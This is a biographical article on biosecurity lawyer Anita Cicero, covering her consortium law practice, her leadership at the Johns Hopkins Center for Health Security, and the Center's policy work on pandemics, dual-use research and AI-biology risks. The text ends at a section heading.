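# Anita Cicero: from lawyer to deputy director of the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security

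## Legal career before 2010: the Justice Department and pharmaceutical consortia

Anita Cicero is an American lawyer who works on biosecurity at the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, a research and policy institute that studies epidemics and biological attacks. She joined the center in 2010 as deputy director and chief operating officer under Tom Inglesby, the physician who directs it. She is now Senior Strategic Advisor, according to her staff profile there, *Anita Cicero, JD*. She came to the field through law rather than medicine or laboratory work. For years her job was to get rival drug companies to agree on a position and then present it to governments.

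Biosecurity is work to prevent, detect and respond to biological harm, especially the deliberate misuse of biology. A medical countermeasure is a drug, vaccine or diagnostic test that governments or companies hold or develop for an epidemic or attack. Dual-use research has good aims, but its results could also help someone cause harm. A biological AI model is trained mainly on large amounts of biological data, such as genetic sequences or protein structures, rather than ordinary text. Cicero's legal practice already involved countermeasures, and she worked on dual-use research and biological AI models later, at the Center.

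### From environmental litigation to consortia

Cicero knew in high school that she wanted to go to law school, according to Faegre Drinker's *Alumni Spotlight* (2021), a profile from the successor to her old law firm. She studied at Oberlin College in Ohio and then at Yale Law School. Her published biographies give no year for either degree, but they list nearly two decades of legal practice before she joined the Center, which puts her first legal job in the early 1990s.

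That job was at the US Department of Justice, which she entered through its Honors Program, a hiring route for new lawyers. As a trial attorney in the Environmental Enforcement Section, she represented the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) in civil cases under the two main federal laws against air and water pollution and the 1980 "Superfund" law, which makes polluters pay to clean up hazardous waste sites. The fullest account of this work is in the *Annual Report 2010-2011* (2011) of the Center for Biosecurity of UPMC, as the Center was then called. She then joined the environmental practice of a law firm, which her biographies do not name, and continued to litigate.

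Cicero said in 2021 that as a young woman she had found it hard to picture a legal career without litigation, and that it took her a while to see that litigation "wasn't the best fit for my natural gifts and talents". She left litigation with the help of Jim Jamieson, a partner at Gardner Carton & Douglas who helped run the firm's pharmaceutical consortium practice and brought her into that work. Both later became partners at another firm, Drinker Biddle & Reath.

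Part of the appeal was travel, and she recalled trips to Timbuktu, Burkina Faso, China and Japan. She also liked the purpose of the clients' work, since drug companies can help cancer patients or defeat malaria, and she was asking herself how to make a positive change in the world. She spoke most fully about how the work differed from litigation, where a lawyer advises a client on how to win. In a consortium the task was "bringing players together to come up with a common purpose", and the goals were often matters of policy or regulation rather than strictly legal. Cicero gave this account to a sympathetic outlet, an alumni newsletter, more than ten years after leaving the firm, but its outline, from trial work to consortia, agrees with the biography the Center printed in 2011.

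### What a pharmaceutical consortium does

A pharmaceutical consortium is a group of drug companies, usually competitors, that work together on a problem none of them can solve alone. One example is weaknesses in the global drug supply chain, according to *Mary Devlin Capizzi*, Faegre Drinker's profile of another Washington partner with a consortium practice. The companies still compete over their products, but they share an interest in how a rule is written or how a regulator will judge a certain kind of evidence.

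Cicero told The Washington Times in 2009 that Drinker Biddle regularly convened groups of companies with common goals and gave them secretarial and legal support, with each company paying a "pro rata" share of the cost. Such a group may have no staff, bank account or legal existence of its own. The lawyer calls the meetings, works with the members to find a position they can all accept, drafts it, and presents it to the officials they need to persuade. Competition law limits what rivals may agree among themselves, which is another reason to have a lawyer present.

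Cicero's consortia addressed issues including patient privacy and the conduct of clinical trials. According to the Center for Biosecurity of UPMC, she led projects on compliance with international environmental treaties, cross-border data protection and security laws, and protections for trial participants. In the United States she dealt with Congress, her former client the EPA, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), and three departments: Defense, State, and Health and Human Services. Abroad, she dealt with the European Commission and the World Health Organization.

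One of the two consortium clients named in the Center's profile was the International Pharmaceutical Aerosols Consortium, whose members were drug companies. Her work on environmental treaties was probably for this group. The Montreal Protocol of 1987 set out to eliminate the ozone-depleting gases that were then the usual propellant in asthma inhalers, so inhaler makers had a strong common interest in how governments applied the treaty. None of the biographies makes this connection, but it would explain how an environmental lawyer became useful to drug companies. The Washington Times could find no incorporation papers for the consortium, and Senate records showed that it had paid Drinker Biddle more than $250,000 since 2007.

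### The Alliance for Biosecurity

Her other named client, the Alliance for Biosecurity, led more directly to her later career. It formed in 2005 to speed up the development of medical countermeasures. Cicero told The Washington Times that the alliance would let companies, academic institutions and the government work together toward that goal.

The companies struggled because they had only one customer, the US government. Under Project BioShield, the government had a reserve of $5.6 billion to spend over ten years on countermeasures for its emergency stockpile. A company could win an early research grant and later a purchase contract, but little public money covered the expensive years of testing and scale-up in between. People in the industry called this gap the "valley of death". Private investors were reluctant to fill it because the government might buy a rival's product or nothing at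 all.

David Wright, the chief executive of a biodefense company called PharmAthene and co-chair of the Alliance, put the group's case to a House subcommittee in April 2006. His written testimony, in the hearing record of the U.S. Congress, described a consortium of the Center and 12 companies. GlaxoSmithKline, Pfizer and Chiron were among them, along with smaller firms that lived largely on biodefense. Wright asked for three things:

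- One authority in charge of countermeasures, with staff who understood commercial drug development. It would set priorities for early research together with the National Institutes of Health, pay for advanced development, and oversee all buying for the stockpile.
- Earlier and fuller information for industry, including expected quantities and dates of purchase, regular planning briefings, and access to government data on animal models of disease.
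- More money. Wright noted that only about 8 percent of drugs entering first-phase human trials ever reach approval, and argued that companies would not accept such odds without a market they could rely on. If Congress could not find the funds, it could offer indirect rewards such as longer marketing exclusivity, as it already did for drugs against rare diseases.

Wright suggested that the Biomedical Advanced Research and Development Agency, then a proposal before the Senate, could serve as the central authority if Congress gave it clear powers. By October 2008 it existed as the Biomedical Advanced Research and Development Authority, and the Alliance was asking Congress to give it more than $900 million for advanced development. It is hard to judge how much the Alliance's lobbying contributed to the agency's creation, because other witnesses at the same hearing had also asked Congress to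 close the funding gap.

Tara O'Toole, then the Center's director, helped found the Alliance, served as its unpaid strategic director, and signed more than a dozen of its letters to Congress and federal agencies. She told Congress in writing that the Alliance's purpose was to protect the Center's standing as an "honest broker" between drug companies and the government. The Alliance seems to have been meant to let companies make their case through a separate body while the Center kept its independence. The separation was incomplete, since the Center was on the Alliance's membership list and O'Toole signed the letters with both titles. Alliance officials said, however, that no money passed between the two organizations.

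It is less clear when Cicero began working for the Alliance. By 2009 she was a lawyer at Drinker Biddle and served as the Alliance's legal counsel and one of its registered lobbyists in Washington. According to the Center's annual report, she managed a consortium on countermeasure policy. The report doesn't name the consortium, but the description fits the Alliance well. At the US government's invitation, the consortium gave it analysis on strategy and organizational capacity. The consortium also recommended ways to show that a countermeasure works when it can't be tested on people.

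This second piece of work addressed the problem that researchers cannot ethically expose volunteers to anthrax or smallpox to test whether a drug works. Since May 2002, the FDA has therefore been able to approve such products based on efficacy studies in animals, under the Animal Rule. Aebersold (2011), in *FDA Experience with Medical Countermeasures under the Animal Rule*, counted only two drug approvals in the rule's first nine years, despite heavy federal spending on countermeasures.

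The Alliance drew criticism in 2009, when President Obama nominated O'Toole to a senior post at the Department of Homeland Security. The Washington Times reported that O'Toole had left the Alliance off a government ethics filing, and that the group had spent more than $500,000 on lobbying since 2005. The department's ethics official replied that O'Toole had nothing to disclose, because an unincorporated group had "no legal existence". Watchdog groups accepted that the arrangement was legal but called it "stealth lobbying", because the public could not see how much each company paid or whether one company had more control than the others.

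Cicero, responding for the Alliance, said that it complied with all federal laws, published its membership and letters on a website, and did not lobby for the commercial interests of any individual member.

The first part of this defense is fairly convincing, since even the critics did not allege a breach of the law. The second part is harder to accept in full. Wright, PharmAthene's chief executive, signed the letter asking for more money for the agency that would award a contract his company was seeking, to supply 25 million doses of anthrax vaccine. A larger budget would have helped the industry in general, as Cicero said, but Wright himself had told Congress that the government would buy only one product, or a few, in each category. It is hard to separate the industry's interest from a single bidder's in such a small market.

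The matter reached the Senate floor, where Senator John McCain had the whole newspaper article, including Cicero's statements, printed in the Congressional Record's *Nomination of Tara Jeanne O'Toole to Be Under Secretary* (2009). McCain had sent O'Toole nearly two dozen questions and still had concerns about the disclosure, but he did not hold up the vote, and the Senate confirmed her.

Cicero may have met Inglesby through the Alliance, but no biography, interview or hearing record shows how they met or who proposed her for deputy director. Inglesby was O'Toole's deputy at the Center from 2004 to 2009, including when O'Toole helped to found the Alliance and throughout the group's first years. He became director in November 2009, and Cicero succeeded him as deputy a few months later.

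### The Washington office and the move to the Center

Before she left Drinker Biddle, Cicero was also the managing partner in charge of its Washington office, responsible for more than 300 lawyers and staff. Her biographies do not give the date she took over. Managing an office of that size was better preparation for her job at the Center than legal practice alone, because the Center hired her to run its operations and budget as well as to work on policy.

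Cicero's biodefense work at the firm continued after she left. Maureen Hardwick, who later held the same post of managing partner, inherited from her a client concerned with anthrax, smallpox, bioterrorism and emerging diseases, according to Bisnow's *Drinker Biddle's New DC MP*. The article does not name the client, which was probably the Alliance. It describes Cicero as Hardwick's mentor, and Hardwick, like Cicero, had started out in trials before switching to consortia. The article is undated, but it mentions that the client had just helped to win reauthorization of the Pandemic and All Hazards Preparedness Act, which suggests it was written in 2013.

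The 2021 profile gives two dates for Cicero's departure from the firm. Its text has her leaving for the Center in 2010, while the header lists her as a partner from May 1997 to February 2019. The Center's annual report confirms that she changed jobs in 2010, placing her arrival in "early 2010" and listing her among the Center's executive officers in 2010-2011. Faegre Drinker does not explain the later date, which could be a clerical error or could reflect a formal tie that she kept.

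Cicero said in 2021 that the firm had prepared her for her work at the Center, much of which was "an art of negotiation and compromise" and of building bridges between parties. In her view, public health experts often know the right way to do something, but politics, governance and limited resources get in the way of the perfect solution, and somebody has to find the "sweet spot" between them. She said she had learned to do that both by serving clients and by working out compromises with her own colleagues.

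## Chief operating officer and deputy director under Tom Inglesby, 2010 to 2022

Cicero joined the organization in early 2010. Three physicians, D. A. Henderson, Tara O'Toole and Tom Inglesby, had founded it at Johns Hopkins University in 1998 to study how medicine and public health should prepare for a biological attack. Henderson, the best known of them, had directed the World Health Organization campaign that eradicated smallpox. In November 2003 the group moved to the University of Pittsburgh Medical Center (UPMC), with O'Toole as chief executive, Inglesby in charge of operations and Henderson as senior advisor. UPMC (2003) offered its 20 hospitals and 37,000 employees as a place to test the group's plans before other regions copied them. According to Russo, in *Biodefense pioneers to start new Pittsburgh center*, the offer was also lucrative, and about 20 staff members went with the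 three leaders. The main office stayed in Baltimore.

The Center for Biosecurity of UPMC became the UPMC Center for Health Security on April 30, 2013, according to a press release in SecurityInfoWatch, *Center for Biosecurity of UPMC changes name to UPMC Center for Health* (2013). Inglesby explained in the center's *Annual Report 2012-2013* (2013) that the new name covered epidemics and disasters in general as well as biological threats.

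The Center returned to Johns Hopkins in January 2017, when it joined the university's Bloomberg School of Public Health. An encyclopedia entry, *Johns Hopkins Center for Civilian Biodefense Strategies (1998–2003)*, cites an announcement dated January 16. That date fits a report in Baltimore Fishbowl, a local news site, that the Center returned about a month before a $16 million grant from Open Philanthropy, a grantmaking organization. The grant was for three years of work on global biological risks, one of the areas Cicero expanded, according to her staff profile.

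### The division of work

Cicero took over a job Inglesby had held since 2003, according to Pitt Chronicle's *Thomas V. Inglesby Named Director of UPMC Center for Biosecurity*. As director, Inglesby was the Center's main public voice. He testified to Congress, coedited the journal *Biosecurity and Bioterrorism*, chaired an advisory board on preparedness at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), and still saw patients every week in an HIV clinic.

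Cicero directed operations, strategic and budget planning, and program development, according to her profile in the Center for Biosecurity of UPMC's *Annual Report 2011-2012* (2012). Her later profile from the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security adds health security policy to her duties. She was a lawyer but did not work as in-house counsel.

The staff list for 2011-2012 has 30 names, about a tenth of the number Cicero had been responsible for at Drinker Biddle. Thirteen were associates and analysts, who did most of the research. The center had a separate chief financial officer, so Cicero's work on the budget was probably more planning than accounting. That year's annual report doesn't list her or Inglesby on any of the project teams. They seem mostly to have chosen the work and presented its results to officials, although both are credited on some of the research, including a 2011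 study of how state and local health departments track disease.

The partnership seems to have become more equal. Inglesby signed the director's letter alone in 2012, but he and Cicero both signed the letter in the UPMC Center for Health Security's *Annual Report* (2016).

### Projects of the early years

Cicero's 2012 profile credits her with expanding the Center's work on epidemics, nuclear resilience and international programs. As part of the nuclear work, Monica Schoch-Spana, a senior associate, led a group that wrote a checklist to help cities protect their residents from fallout after a nuclear detonation. Another team interviewed more than 90 experts about the 2011 Fukushima accident and recommended that the United States reassess the emergency planning zones around its reactors.

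Kunal Rambhia and colleagues surveyed a representative sample of acute care hospitals about epidemics and other disasters, and 94 percent of those that responded belonged to a local coalition for emergency response. Senior government leaders asked the Center to start a fellowship for people entering the field, and it picked its first 25 fellows from more than 150 applicants.

The US Departments of Defense and Homeland Security and the British Home Office asked the Center how the industrial use of biology would affect national security over the next five to ten years. Gigi Kwik Gronvall, a senior associate, carried out the study with Rambhia and Ryan Morhard, a legal analyst; Cicero was not on the team. The researchers interviewed dozens of experts and brought British and American officials, academics and companies together in November 2011. They examined how easily states, small groups and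 individuals could obtain the new tools, whether for business, recreation or harm. They also asked how the technology would affect American competitiveness, since a policy that reduced the danger could also reduce the benefit to the country. The Center released the report, *The Industrialization of Biology and Its Impact on National Security*, in June 2012.

### Joint writing with Inglesby

In the fall of 2011, the Center marked the tenth anniversary of the 2001 anthrax letters by publishing *A Crossroads in Biosecurity*, a collection of essays by its staff. Inglesby and Cicero wrote the strategic overview, which urged the field to reject "the road of diminishing capacity, benign neglect, or gradually lowered expectations" and commit to real improvements over the next decade. Their colleagues' essays covered specific problems such as laboratory security, disease surveillance and the cost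 of cleaning up anthrax. Inglesby made a similar case to a Senate committee that October, asking for renewed effort on countermeasures, public health, surveillance, hospitals and decontamination.

Good evidence supported the warning about capacity. Thomas Frieden, then director of the CDC, told the Center's anniversary conference that state and local health departments had 44,000 fewer workers than two years earlier. Early in 2012 the Center's budget analysts found that the president's request for 2013 included large cuts to preparedness grants and to the national stockpile of medicines. The total looked flat only because the government had merged biodefense programs with others in its accounts.

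The two wrote together again in December 2011, this time with Henderson, about engineered H5N1 bird flu. The naturally occurring virus is extremely lethal in most animals but does not spread easily between people. Scientists had engineered it to spread among ferrets, to learn how it might evolve to cause a severe human pandemic. The dispute over this dual-use research was whether the knowledge was worth the risk of an accident or deliberate misuse.

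In their editorial "The Risk of Engineering a Highly Transmissible H5N1 Virus", Inglesby, Cicero and Henderson argued for caution. Within a week, a federal panel asked scientific journals to withhold details of the experiments. In January the researchers agreed to a temporary halt, but in February a WHO panel supported eventually publishing the work. The editorial is the earliest sign in Cicero's record of an interest in dual-use research, which she worked on for WHO ten years later.

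### China and other Asian countries

Cicero launched the Center's effort to bring together American and Chinese scientists and health officials who worked on epidemics. The CDC and its Chinese counterpart already had a strong partnership, but Inglesby wrote that outside it, each country knew little about the other's preparations.

The Center held its first large meeting on the subject in Washington on May 15, 2012. The Chinese speakers included Zijian Feng, who ran the health emergency center at China's CDC; Fan Wu, the director of Shanghai's disease control agency; and researchers from the Chinese Academy of Sciences and a military medical university. The Americans came from the CDC, the State Department, the Department of Health and Human Services, and the health departments of New York City and Harris County, Texas. Brent Scowcroft, a former national security advisor, gave the keynote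 address. Speakers from each country explained how it responds to major outbreaks, and the participants considered where the two countries could work together.

The aims and immediate results were modest. Inglesby reported no agreement or joint program, only the hope of further exchanges. But Cicero continued to do biosecurity work connected to China. She was later one of the project leads for the Tianjin Biosecurity Guidelines, named after the Chinese city, which concern codes of conduct for scientists, according to InterAcademy Partnership's *Principles gaps and challenges biorisk management*. WHO cited the guidelines in 2022 as an example of a tool for managing biological risk. They were a more lasting product than the 2012 conference, though it would be too much to credit the conference with them.

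Cicero also launched initiatives with India, Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, the Philippines and Indonesia, again to improve mutual understanding of health security, and wrote or cowrote work on biosecurity in South-East Asia. Her projects on Taiwan aimed to assess and improve its preparedness for public health emergencies. Taiwan's health ministry helped fund the Center in 2016, so it probably paid for at least some of that work.

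### COVID-19

In 2020 and 2021 Cicero co-led the Center's policy work on the COVID-19 pandemic. She told Faegre Drinker in November 2021 that the Center had advised the White House, the CDC, the Department of Defense, the Department of Health and Human Services, some foreign governments, and governors and mayors. The Center helped write the health protocols for President Biden's inauguration, and one staff member worked almost full time on protocols for the Olympics. Officials sought the Center's advice, but it's harder to tell how often they followed it.

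In 2020 the Center launched the Capitol Hill Steering Committee on Pandemic Preparedness and Health Security, which provides briefings and analysis to congressional staff. Its co-chairs come from both parties. In 2021 they included Democratic Senators Tammy Baldwin and Bob Casey and Republican Senator Richard Burr, all members of the Senate's health committee.

The pandemic also strained the Center's staff. Cicero said there was "a lot of burnout" and that she was spending much of her time on how to lead them through it. She hoped to add people and funding in the coming months, but acknowledged that she might be looking for an "off ramp" herself.

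### The 2021 Senate testimony

Cicero testified to the Senate health committee on July 27, 2021. The other witnesses were a Washington State health official, a critical care director from a New Orleans hospital and an executive of the Biotechnology Innovation Organization, a trade group, according to the Senate HELP Committee's *The Path Forward* (2021).

In her written statement *The Path Forward* (Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, 2021), Cicero called for the country to prepare before an outbreak instead of trying to catch up during one. She supported spending $30 billion on pandemic preparedness over four years, a proposal that was then part of President Biden's American Jobs Plan.

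Her first recommendation was a program for "Disease X", a name for a future epidemic disease that nobody has yet identified. The Biomedical Advanced Research and Development Authority (BARDA), the agency whose budget the Alliance for Biosecurity had lobbied for, had a good record of developing countermeasures with private companies. But it worked from a fixed list of known threats and had no lasting program for anything else.

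Cicero proposed preparing for families of viruses. Nobody can predict which virus will cause the next pandemic, but some families are more likely to produce one because their members tend to be lethal, to spread easily or to pass between people without symptoms. BARDA could develop vaccine technologies suited to those families in advance, then adapt them once a new virus appeared. She said in one passage that this should take a few months and in another that it should take weeks. She called her proposals realistic but didn't estimate how likely the program was to meet either target.

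She made four other main recommendations:

- Better masks. Health workers had used much the same masks and respirators for decades. BARDA should set out what a better one must do, help American manufacturers to expand, and leave the national stockpile to buy enough for a severe pandemic. The government should also set standards for masks sold to the public.
- Home tests for infectious diseases. It had taken more than a year to get COVID-19 tests into people's homes, and many people could not afford them. BARDA should fund more home tests, the FDA should simplify their approval, and Medicare, Medicaid and private insurers should pay for them.
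- Modern data systems for state and local health departments, some of which still relied on paper and fax machines. Congress had provided $1 billion, but the work would take years, and nobody was collecting data on mild infections in vaccinated people or tracking school outbreaks centrally.
- Permanent funding for a national center to forecast epidemics. Congress had provided $500 million for this center and for better data, and Cicero wanted it in the regular annual budget.

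Most of these proposals dealt with failures that COVID-19 had already exposed. The Disease X proposal was more speculative, because the government would have to pay for years of work on viruses that might never cause an epidemic.

### The Disease X Act

Baldwin turned the first recommendation into a bill, which she formally introduced on August 5, 2021. It would have given BARDA $500 million a year for four years, according to her office's *Baldwin Introduces Disease X Act to Respond to Future Viral Outbreaks*. The money was for American companies, with a quarter reserved for those with fewer than 500 employees. Cicero endorsed the bill in Baldwin's announcement, and Casey was one of its sponsors.

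The bill involved some of the same mixed interests as the Alliance's earlier campaign for BARDA. Two companies that supported it, FluGen and AttWill Medical Solutions, stood to benefit from such a program, and BARDA had been one of the Center's funders in 2016. These interests don't make the proposal a bad one, and the gap that Cicero described was real.

The bill died in committee, according to LegiScan's *Disease X Act* (2021). Members of both parties introduced new bills in the House and the Senate in June 2023. Cicero called the new version "a major leap forward" in the announcement from the Office of Senator Tillis (2023), Baldwin's Republican partner on the Senate bill. But it would have authorized only $40 million a year from 2024 to 2028, or $200 million in all, a tenth of the original sum, according to BillTrack50's *Disease X Act of 2023* (2023). Neither bill got out of committee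 before that Congress ended in January 2025.

The idea survived in a broader bill to renew the Pandemic and All-Hazards Preparedness Act, the main federal law on health emergencies. One section would encourage BARDA to prepare for Disease X by working on dangerous virus families, according to the Senate HELP Committee's *PAHPARA Section by Section*. Many parts of the existing law expired in September 2023, and Congress extended several of them only temporarily (Congressional Research Service, 2025). The renewal was still overdue in February 2026, according to Murphy's *The Future of PAHPA and National Public Health Preparedness* (2026). The testimony therefore shaped several bills, but by then Congress had not enacted the program Cicero asked for.

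### Dual-use research at the World Health Organization

Cicero spent part of 2021 helping WHO write guidance on dual-use research. Inglesby had taken part in WHO's first discussions of the subject in 2020, and Cicero joined when the drafting began.

Cicero was rapporteur of two WHO working groups, one on tools and mechanisms from May to September 2021 and another on scenarios from November 2021 to January 2022, according to WHO's *Global guidance framework for the responsible use of the life sciences* (2022). A rapporteur reports a group's conclusions. Her biographies describe her as the chair of both groups. WHO named a rapporteur for each group but no chairs, so the rapporteurs may well have led the discussions too. Cicero was also an ordinary member of two of the other three groups.

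The group on tools and mechanisms had 13 members, from countries including Algeria, China, Germany, Lebanon and Namibia. It worked out how people and institutions could reduce the risks of biological research through measures such as laws, codes of ethics and reviews of planned experiments. Many countries had no biosecurity laws, and many research institutions had no system for managing biological risks. The group's work contributed to a section of the framework that sets out options for ten kinds of reader, including national governments, funders, publishers and private companies.

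The second group came out of a September 2021 consultation, where participants agreed on the general approach. According to WHO (2021), the next step was to write case studies and scenarios to test it. The finished framework has seven scenarios, on subjects such as gene therapy, DNA synthesis and international research on dangerous pathogens.

An earlier summary, WHO's *Towards a global guidance framework for the responsible use of life sciences* (2022), used shorter scenarios of the same kind. In one, a hospital laboratory finds that vials of a dangerous virus are missing during an outbreak of the same disease in a neighboring country. Readers must consider who had access to the freezers, whether the hospital had screened its staff, and whom the technician should tell. In another, a journal editor cannot decide whether a paper on influenza contains information that someone could misuse,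 a problem similar to the one the H5N1 experiments had raised.

WHO published the summary, with eight recommendations, in May 2022 and the full framework that September. In these nonbinding recommendations, WHO urged governments to adopt and enforce policies on biological risk, universities to teach the subject, and funders and publishers to promote safer practice. Soumya Swaminathan, then WHO's chief scientist, called the framework a starting point that countries would need to adapt.

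The summary also warned that biology was converging with other fields, including artificial intelligence, and that existing rules did not always cover the resulting risks. Cicero later joined WHO's standing advisory group on the subject, according to WHO's *Technical Advisory Group on the Responsible Use of the Life Sciences*.

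## How the Center took up artificial intelligence, 2023 to 2024

AI became part of the Center's public work in the fall of 2023, about a year after WHO published the guidance on dual-use research that Cicero had helped to write. On October 30, President Biden signed an executive order directing federal agencies to study, among other things, whether AI could make biological weapons easier to design or obtain. Over the next fourteen months, the Center's staff testified to Congress, met with the leading AI companies and answered seven requests for comment from federal bodies. Cicero and Inglesby also coauthored a preprint and two journal articles on the subject.

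### Inglesby's testimony and the two harms

Inglesby (2023) told a Senate health subcommittee on November 8 that two biological harms from AI deserved priority over all others (*Testimony of Tom Inglesby, MD*). He said AI could make it easier to bring back dangerous viruses that are extinct or survive only in laboratories, and could help someone create an entirely new biological threat that could start a pandemic. He said more study was needed, but called the early technical studies he had heard about in briefings "quite worrying". He did not describe those studies.

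The Center has focused on these two harms ever since. Its later advice to the government and its current AI page, *AIxBio* (the Center's shorthand for AI combined with biotechnology), describe them in nearly the same words, though the page adds epidemics among animals and plants. This focus left out anthrax, which had preoccupied American biodefense since 2001 but does not spread efficiently between people. The Center reasoned that an attack with such an agent could be terrible but would not grow beyond control.

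Both harms were familiar from the Center's work on dual-use research. Inglesby compared advanced AI models to experiments that make pathogens more dangerous, which the government already reviewed with special care. A few months later, Pannu, Bloomfield and colleagues (2024) drew the same link in *Response to RFI Related to NIST's Assignments*, writing that their work on dual-use oversight had taught them to define the risks of concern clearly. Cicero was one of the five authors.

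The testimony also extended the Center's work on synthesis screening. Laboratories routinely order synthetic DNA and RNA from commercial suppliers. A supplier that screens its orders compares each requested sequence with those of dangerous organisms and checks that the customer is legitimate. Most large suppliers belong to an industry group, formed in 2009, that sets voluntary screening standards, according to the National Academies' *The Age of AI in the Life Sciences* (2025). Biden's order required federally funded researchers to buy only from suppliers that screen. Inglesby asked Congress to extend the rule to every American buyer, which he understood the president lacked the authority to do alone. He also wanted an international agreement, since about 60 percent of the market was outside North America.

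Inglesby's other main request was for Congress to close a gap in the order. The order made companies report the results of certain safety tests on their most powerful models, but it did not make them run the tests. It was also unclear what the government could do if a model failed. Inglesby wanted Congress to require testing and to have an agency audit the models and propose what further powers it needed, such as the power to pause a model's development. He was most worried about models that developers publish for anyone to download, because nobody can recall them afterward.

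### A meeting with the AI companies

Three weeks later, on November 29, the Center brought 51 people together at a Washington hotel. Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI sent staff. Officials came from the White House and five federal departments, and members of the British Cabinet Office joined remotely. Inglesby opened the meeting, and Cicero is on the list of participants. The group discussed what new legal requirements AI developers should face beyond the executive order, and how to enforce them.

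The format resembled Cicero's old consortium practice in bringing competing companies together with their likely regulators, though no record shows that she designed it. The Center collected participants' views and, rather than seeking a common position, published its own conclusions on December 19 (Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, 2023). The discussion was not for attribution, so it is impossible to tell which proposals the companies supported.

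The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security's *Advancing Governance Models for Frontier for AIxBio* (2023) proposed that the government bar the release of highly capable models until independent experts had tested them for pandemic risks and the developers had dealt with any risks found. It also proposed a standing forum where companies, officials and biosecurity experts could share sensitive results, because the companies understood their models and the officials and experts understood the threats.

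It also asked Congress for a law that would make developers liable for harm if they fell below a set standard of care, and give some protection to those who behaved responsibly. Such a law might override conflicting state laws, which would probably have appealed to the companies. In a footnote, the Center acknowledged that it was "still unclear" how far these models would lower the barriers to making biological weapons.

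### Advice to federal agencies

The executive order set deadlines, and the agencies began asking for comments. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which writes technical standards, had to produce guidelines for testing AI. In the February 2024 response that Cicero coauthored, Pannu and colleagues urged NIST to begin with pandemic risks because it had little time. They recommended testing whether a model gave users dangerous information or abilities beyond what they could get from public sources. If it did, they wanted the developer to hold the model back until the problem was fixed.

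In March the Center advised another agency on models with open weights. The weights are the numbers that determine how a trained model works, and anyone who has them can run the model and change it. The Center's *Response to NTIA RFC on Dual Use Foundation Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024) cited MIT researchers who had spent $200 on computing to remove one open model's safeguards against answering questions about virology. The Center acknowledged that openness benefited society and safety research. It suggested that the government consider narrow export controls in the future, and argued that what open models could do at the time was "a poor proxy" for what they would soon be able to do.

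In April, Hopkins, Pannu and colleagues (2024) wrote to a national commission on biotechnology on behalf of the Center and three other organizations. *Response to the NSCEB's Interim Report and AIxBio Policy Options* lists Inglesby as an author but not Cicero.

By September the Center was paying more attention to biological AI models. NIST had written its draft guidance mainly with general-purpose systems in mind, and the Center, in its *NIST AI 800-1, Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2024), asked NIST to cover biological models explicitly. The Center's main example was ESM3, a protein model released that June and trained on data from 2.78 billion proteins.

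Biological models are also harder to test than chatbots. An expert can read a chatbot's answer and judge whether it is dangerous, but may not be able to judge a string of genetic code until somebody tries it in a laboratory. That test could be dangerous and might produce harmful information that nobody had before. The Center recommended harmless substitutes, such as testing whether a model could design a benign organism.

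### The case for mandatory evaluation

*AI and biosecurity* (Bloomfield, Pannu and colleagues, 2024), published in Science on August 22, 2024, was the fullest statement of the Center's position in this period. It argued that governments should require the most advanced biological AI models to be tested for dangerous capabilities before they are released. Cicero and Inglesby are the last two of the ten authors. Both received support for the work from Effective Giving and from Open Philanthropy, which had funded the Center since at least 2017.

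The paper built on a promise that model developers had made earlier in 2024. In the Responsible AI x Biodesign statement, researchers committed to testing their models before release and to buying synthetic DNA and RNA only from suppliers that screen orders. Cicero and Inglesby signed as supporters, and by August the statement had 175 signatories, according to TIME.

Bloomfield and colleagues considered such pledges valuable but insufficient. Academic developers are under pressure to publish quickly, many know little about biosecurity, and they had no standard test to use. Society does not rely on voluntary ethics alone to protect people in medical trials or to keep live Ebola virus secure, and Bloomfield and colleagues argued that it should not here either.

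Their best evidence was Evo, a model trained on genomes. As a precaution, its developers had left viruses that infect humans, other animals and plants out of the training data. They then published the weights, as academics usually do. Within weeks, other scientists had trained the model further on data about viruses that infect people. Those viruses were from a harmless family, but the episode showed how easily others can undo a developer's precautions once a model is public. Three of the Science authors had also worked on Evo, so the criticism came partly from inside the field.

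### Which models, and what the tests would involve

The authors wanted to leave most biological AI alone. They proposed pre-release evaluation for a model that met either of two conditions:

- Its developers trained it on very large amounts of biological sequence or structure data with very large computing resources, for example more than 10^26 operations (a 1 followed by 26 zeros).
- Its developers used less computing but trained it on especially sensitive data that is not widely available, such as new data linking the genes of viruses to their capacity for pandemic spread.

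The computing threshold of 10^26 operations looks too high. It came from the executive order, which used that figure for AI models in general but 10^23 for those trained mainly on biological data. In December, the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security's *Response to AISI's RFI on Safety Considerations* (2024) used the lower figure and called it the current frontier for biological models. If that was right, the August threshold would have covered few or no biological models then in existence. Coverage would have depended almost entirely on the condition about sensitive data, for which the August proposal set no minimum amount of computing. The proposal did call for regulators to have some freedom to change the definitions as the technology developed.

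A federal agency would oversee the evaluations, working with the US AI Safety Institute, a new government body for testing AI. Evaluators would test whether a model could plausibly make a pathogen more transmissible, more virulent or better at evading immunity and medical countermeasures. Officials would start with a presumption in favor of openness and set the thresholds for concern in advance. If a model crossed one, they could limit who had access to it, or require the developer to keep the weights private and let people use the model only through a controlled online service.

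Some of the tools already existed. The December response described how ESM3's developers had compared a version trained without data on potentially dangerous viral proteins with one trained on the full dataset. The restricted version was worse at predicting how mutations affect viral proteins but about as good on proteins in general. The developers had adapted an ordinary performance test for the comparison, and the Center thought other companies could do the same at little extra cost.

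Bloomfield and colleagues wanted the rules to bind private companies as well as universities. American oversight of dual-use research mostly depends on federal funding, so a company that spends its own money can fall outside it. Google DeepMind had developed the AlphaFold series, some of the world's leading models for predicting protein structures, and the authors expected industry's share of such models to grow as training required more computing. Their proposal had a precedent in drug regulation, where the FDA requires any trial a company uses to seek approval to meet ethical standards, whoever pays for it. Cicero had worked on the conduct of such trials for her consortium clients.

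The authors also counted where the developers of these models worked. They took an existing database of biological models and looked up the location of every author of the 59 relevant publications:

| Country | Share of publications with an author there |
|---|---|
| United States | 58% |
| United Kingdom | 19% |
| China | 14% |
| Germany | 14% |

Americans were even more prominent among the 20 models that had used the most computing, 18 of which had a US author. The paper's authors therefore considered the United States a sensible place to begin. But a purely American law would have limited reach, since about two in five of the publications had no US author. The count also covers only published work, so it would miss any model that a company kept to itself.

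### Why synthesis screening is not enough

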